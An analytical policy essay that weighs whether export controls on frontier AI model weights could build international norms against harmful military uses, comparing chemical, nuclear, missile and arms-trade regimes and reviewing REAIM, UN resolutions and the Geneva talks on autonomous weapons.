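The Australia Group began after Iraq attacked Iranian troops with chemical weapons made from ingredients it had bought through ordinary trade. Using poison gas in war had been illegal since 1925, so the group's task was to stop companies from helping anyone break an existing rule. Its members, now 42 states and the EU, judge exports by common guidelines. *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items* (Brockmann and Héau, 2025) treats such controls as a way for states to carry out their obligations on biological weapons. An official who refuses to license a fermenter can tell the buyer which rule the feared use would break.

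Chemical weapons also provide some evidence that suppliers can restrict others first and themselves later. When the Australia Group formed, the United States still had a large chemical arsenal, and in 1987 it began making new shells. It signed the treaty banning possession in 1993 and destroyed the last of its declared stock in 2023. But diplomats were negotiating the treaty before the group existed, so its export controls probably did more to enforce the ban than to bring it about.

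Nuclear exports are the strongest example of licence conditions limiting military use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered states access to peaceful nuclear technology if they agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Since 1992, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have generally sold reactors and fuel only to states that open all their nuclear activities to international inspectors. The condition works because inspectors can weigh uranium and seal centrifuges. It has not led the five recognised nuclear powers, all members of the group, to give up their own weapons.

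Missiles are probably the closest parallel to frontier models, because the technology has a large civilian use in space launch and the supplying states rely on it themselves. The 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime have a strong presumption against exporting missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. The controls helped to end Argentina's Condor II, a missile it was developing with Egypt and Iraq, but North Korea, Iran and Pakistan went on to build their own. No treaty bans the use of such missiles, and the members never proposed to stop using theirs. Russia joined in 1995 and has fired missiles at Ukrainian cities since 2022. In almost 40 years, the regime has slowed the spread of missiles but has not created a norm against using them.

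The Arms Trade Treaty comes closer to a norm on use than any supplier group, because it requires officials to judge the buyer's conduct. More than 110 states have joined since it took effect in 2014, but the United States signed without ratifying and Russia never signed. A government may not approve a transfer if it knows that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or attacks directed at civilians. It must also refuse an export if it finds an overriding risk of serious violations of the laws of war. These laws already bind the exporter's own soldiers, so the treaty extends an old norm to trade. The treaty covers tanks, aircraft, missiles, small arms and their ammunition and parts. Officials assessing an armed drone would have to consider how its AI selects targets, but model weights exported on their own would fall outside the treaty.

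In October 2016 the United States tried to build a norm around exports by issuing, with more than 40 other governments, a joint declaration on the export and later use of armed drones. The signatories meant to develop it into fuller international standards but never did. China and Israel, both major exporters, did not join. In 2020 the United States loosened its interpretation of the Missile Technology Control Regime so that American companies could sell more large drones.

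### Agreeing what armies should not do

The United States and China have come close to a common description of the item. The American entry of 2025 and the Chinese draft of 2026 both use a threshold of 10^26 training operations, and both exclude weights that are already public. But neither text names a military use that a buyer must avoid, and China's ban on exporting defence agents does not restrict its own army.

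Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI identifies the lack of agreed rules on military use as the main gap. For nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, licensing officers can look to treaties to decide when to refuse. For conventional warfare, governments have talked for years without agreeing which uses of AI are dangerous enough to justify strict controls. He gives the example of Lavender, an Israeli system that helps select targets, whose critics and defenders still have no agreed standard for judging it. An official who receives an application from a foreign defence ministry can consider the country and the buyer's record, but has no international rule on what the ministry may do with the model.

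The gap is narrower for products with one obvious function. SIPRI's (2025) case study of facial recognition finds that governments may need to reclassify some civilian technologies as dual-use once companies build them into military and security equipment. Officials can at least describe how facial recognition could be misused. A frontier model might help a missile engineer, a hacker and someone trying to make a pathogen, so three different supplier groups would each have a reason to discuss it. SIPRI (2019) warned that the groups discuss such cross-cutting technologies separately.

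Brockmann suggests that states announce which end uses of AI should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. This became easier on 5 September 2026, when nearly 130 countries meeting under UN auspices agreed a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A licence for model weights could cite that definition and forbid the buyer from using the weights in such a weapon.

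This would reverse the five steps, because the rule on use would come first and the licence would apply it. It would also be slow. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that in 2025 they were still arguing over whether a definition should include the word "lethal", and whether it should require a weapon to identify a target as well as select and attack it. The wording matters to governments because it determines which of their own weapons a future rule would cover.

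### Conditions that officials cannot check

Weapons exporters often get a signed promise from the buyer about where an item will go and how it will be used. Officials can later visit a base to check whether the missiles are still there. But if a foreign army promised to use a model only for translation and logistics, inspectors could not tell from the weights whether the army was also using it to rank targets, because the weights would be the same either way.

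Brockmann notes that authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics to detect unlawful transfers of software and technology. These methods can show that an exporter sent a file without permission, but they are much less useful for finding out what a foreign military did with it, unless the buyer lets auditors inspect its classified systems. Few defence ministries would agree to that in exchange for a model they could roughly replace with an open one six months later.

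Conditions on use are much easier to enforce on a hosted model, because the developer keeps control of access. But since the June 2026 directive lapsed, no US rule has treated access to a hosted model as an export, and China's draft expressly excludes it. Export licenses are therefore least likely to contain the conditions that would be easiest to enforce. A company can impose them by contract instead, as Anthropic did when it refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons.

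Unlike members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group consult a government that has refused an export before approving a similar one themselves. This keeps suppliers' decisions consistent, but the exchanges are confidential, so buyers learn little from them that could guide their conduct. No group currently has refusals for frontier model weights to exchange, because no state is enforcing a control-list entry for them.

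### Existing declarations on military AI

Governments have meanwhile tried to agree on military use directly, without going through export controls.

| Effort | Support | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | More than 50 states, led by the United States | None | Testing, training, oversight and legal review of military AI |
| REAIM *Pathways to Action* (February 2026) | 45 states on Spain's list; not the United States or China | None | Human responsibility, testing, audit trails and exchange of information |
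| UN resolution on military AI (October 2026) | 171 states in committee | None | A "structured dialogue" on responsible use |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Consensus to continue until 2028 | Undecided | Weapons that attack targets without human intervention |

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Endorsing states make non-binding commitments to measures such as reviewing new systems for compliance with the laws of war, training their operators and keeping the ability to switch them off. Much of it follows rules the US Defense Department had already written for itself. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the revised version dropped this. The declaration has no provisions on exports, general-purpose models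 or model weights.

The Netherlands and South Korea began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The Hague summit that year drew more than 50 endorsements and the 2024 Seoul summit more than 60, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at first, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. China and the United States both endorsed the first document, only the United States endorsed the second, and neither endorsed the third. Before the third summit, Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* noted that Washington would no longer drive the discussions as it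 had at earlier summits.

The A Coruña text does not mention general-purpose models, weights or exports. It mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence once, as possible advances that may outpace methods of checking systems' reliability. REAIM participants also promised to promote capacity-building and "technology cooperation", including for developing countries. Many states at these summits want rules on the use of military AI but also wider access to it, which controls on supply would restrict.

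In the text, participants want systems tied to "defined use cases for which they have been tested and validated", and the Political Declaration has a similar measure on well-defined uses. If armies took this seriously, it would affect frontier models, because a general-purpose model has no single defined use. An army would have to test the same weights separately for summarising intelligence, planning supply routes and proposing targets, and approve them for only some of these tasks.

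UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI have attracted far more states. The 2025 resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Russia, Israel, North Korea, Burundi and the United States voted against. The United States had supported the previous year's version, and its delegation explained the change by warning against "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Seven months later the Commerce Department was claiming the power to decide which foreigners could use two commercial chatbots, so the US government evidently accepts controls on AI that it runs itself.

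A UN committee approved a separate 2025 resolution asking nuclear-armed states to keep nuclear weapons under human control, by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. RSIS points out that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. If these states won't support even the restraint that most people would find easiest to accept, broader limits on military models will be harder to get.

The first UN exchange on military AI took place in Geneva in June 2026. Participants considered options ranging from a ban on AI in targeting to voluntary pledges (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). Russia opposed any binding measure, and the United States did not attend. On 30 October, a General Assembly committee adopted a third resolution, which provides for a "structured dialogue" (Nguyen 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*).

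The UN talks on autonomous weapons ended their three-year mandate on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to continue for two more years. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, which Russian opposition weakened. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the question of whether those regulations would be legally binding has not been settled, and attributes this to resistance from arms producers including the United States.

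Neither the UN's civilian nor its military discussions of AI fully cover a commercial model that ends up in a military headquarters. Bruun and colleagues explain that the UN separates the two areas, and that its new scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI may deal only with non-military uses. In the military discussions, many states want rules based on how militaries use AI, not on the technology itself. Their submissions to the UN secretary-general produced eleven priorities for future talks, including human rights, data governance and autonomy in the use of force, but not transfers of models.

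UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published a ten-step road map for governing military AI in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace and Security* (2025). It is now also approaching suppliers, with voluntary guidelines rather than licences. It began drafting the guidelines in October 2026, when it opened a forum on military AI. Its director, Robin Geiss, argued that choices made in design and development decide whether a system is reliable and can operate lawfully, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). All five recognised nuclear powers fund the centre that runs the forum, so even governments that reject UN resolutions are willing to pay for discussion.

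### The case for starting with supply

Supporters can argue that export controls carry stronger penalties than these declarations. A government that ignores *Pathways to Action* risks criticism at any future summit, while a company that breaks an export licence risks heavy fines and its managers risk prison. Governments reluctant to endorse declarations also still use export controls. In 2026 the United States declined to endorse the REAIM text and stayed away from Geneva, but it wrote a binding rule on rented chips the same year.

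A licence also gives officials and courts a legal basis for intervening, which a court would not have with a voluntary declaration. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter aircraft parts to Israel, because it saw a clear risk that Israeli forces would use the planes in serious violations of the laws of war. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that the appeals court should have left that assessment to ministers, but it still ordered ministers to reconsider the licence.

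Writing an export control makes governments explain which uses they fear. In both its 2025 rule and its November 2026 rule, BIS named the military uses that concerned it, from electronic warfare to disinformation. These explanations are more specific than most summit statements, and diplomats could use them as a first draft of a list of uses that worry everyone. A control imposed by private letter, such as the June 2026 directive to Anthropic, does not provide this benefit.

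Landmines are the best historical evidence that controlling supply can create norms on military use. In 1992 the US Congress banned exports of anti-personnel mines for a year, and it later extended the ban. Other governments adopted their own export bans, and in December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty against using, making, stockpiling or transferring these mines. Limits on sales thus came before limits on use by the sellers' own armies. The comparison has two weaknesses. Campaigners and doctors had already persuaded the public that the weapons were unacceptable by showing how mines harmed civilians, and the United States, which had started the export bans, never joined the treaty.

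### The case against

Exporting states want the same models for their own forces. US troops used the Maven targeting system to help find targets in Iran between February and April 2026, Klare reports, a few months before Washington skipped the Geneva meeting. When Anthropic asked the US military to accept limits on its use of the company's models, the government put the company on a national security blacklist. The same government seems unlikely to write such limits into an export licence as a principle for everyone.

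Meta's policy on Llama followed a similar course. The company had banned all military use of the models. Days after Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese military researchers had ignored the ban, Meta announced an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors.

States that cannot get the weights are likely to see the controls as a denial of technology. The 2025 rule gave them reason to, since it judged buyers mainly by where they were headquartered, and a company could not improve its chances by promising restraint. Russia has made use of this resentment. In November 2026 a UN committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, and Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that AI must not be a monopoly of chosen states or corporations, according to Vesti (2026), a Russian state news outlet. The resolution is about access to AI in general, not military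 use, but governments that voted for it would probably say the same about controls on weights. SIPRI warns that if Western states responded to China's export controls with similar ones, they would further weaken the supplier groups.

Published models carry no enforceable conditions, so a norm built on licences would not cover an army that downloaded an open model. It would apply only to buyers who licensed closed weights, and most of those would be allies of the supplier.

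### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about whether a rule on use must exist before supply controls can support it. The history of chemical weapons suggests that it must. The history of landmines suggests that export bans can at least come before a treaty if people already object to the weapon itself. Public feeling about frontier models is different because armies and hospitals both want them, and the strongest objections are to particular uses such as autonomous killing. The Geneva talks will test whether the rule has to come first. If states agree on regulations by 2028, licensing officers will have a rule to apply. If the talks fail again, officials will have to choose the forbidden uses themselves, and other governments will have less reason to accept their choice.

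The sides also disagree about how much restraint a supplier can obtain from countries that depend on it. In 1979 South Korea accepted a limit on its missiles, initially 180 kilometres, in return for American technology. The two governments ended the last version of the limit in 2021. India rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as unfair, yet in 2008 it repeated its pledge not to test nuclear weapons and opened its civilian reactors to inspection because the Nuclear Suppliers Group was offering to lift a ban on nuclear trade. Both countries accepted limits to get something they could not easily get elsewhere. A supplier of frontier weights can offer a lead of perhaps half a year, which may be enough to get a promise from a civilian company but is unlikely to change how an army fights.

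Nobody has tested whether hosted access to a model could be worth more than a copy of its weights. A developer or its government could offer a foreign defence ministry continuing use of the newest hosted models on condition that humans control attacks, and withdraw access if the ministry broke that condition. The ministry would then have a lasting reason to keep its promise, which it would not have if it held the weights. But it would have to let a foreign company see its military requests, and it would know that the United States cut off its allies along with everyone else in June 2026.

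The strongest evidence would be a controlling state accepting a limit on itself. The United States could publicly rule out its forces using frontier models for any purpose that its licences forbid to others, and China could do the same for the agents in its draft. Neither has done so, and until one does, other governments have good reason to treat weight controls as a way of keeping a military lead, whatever the licence conditions are.
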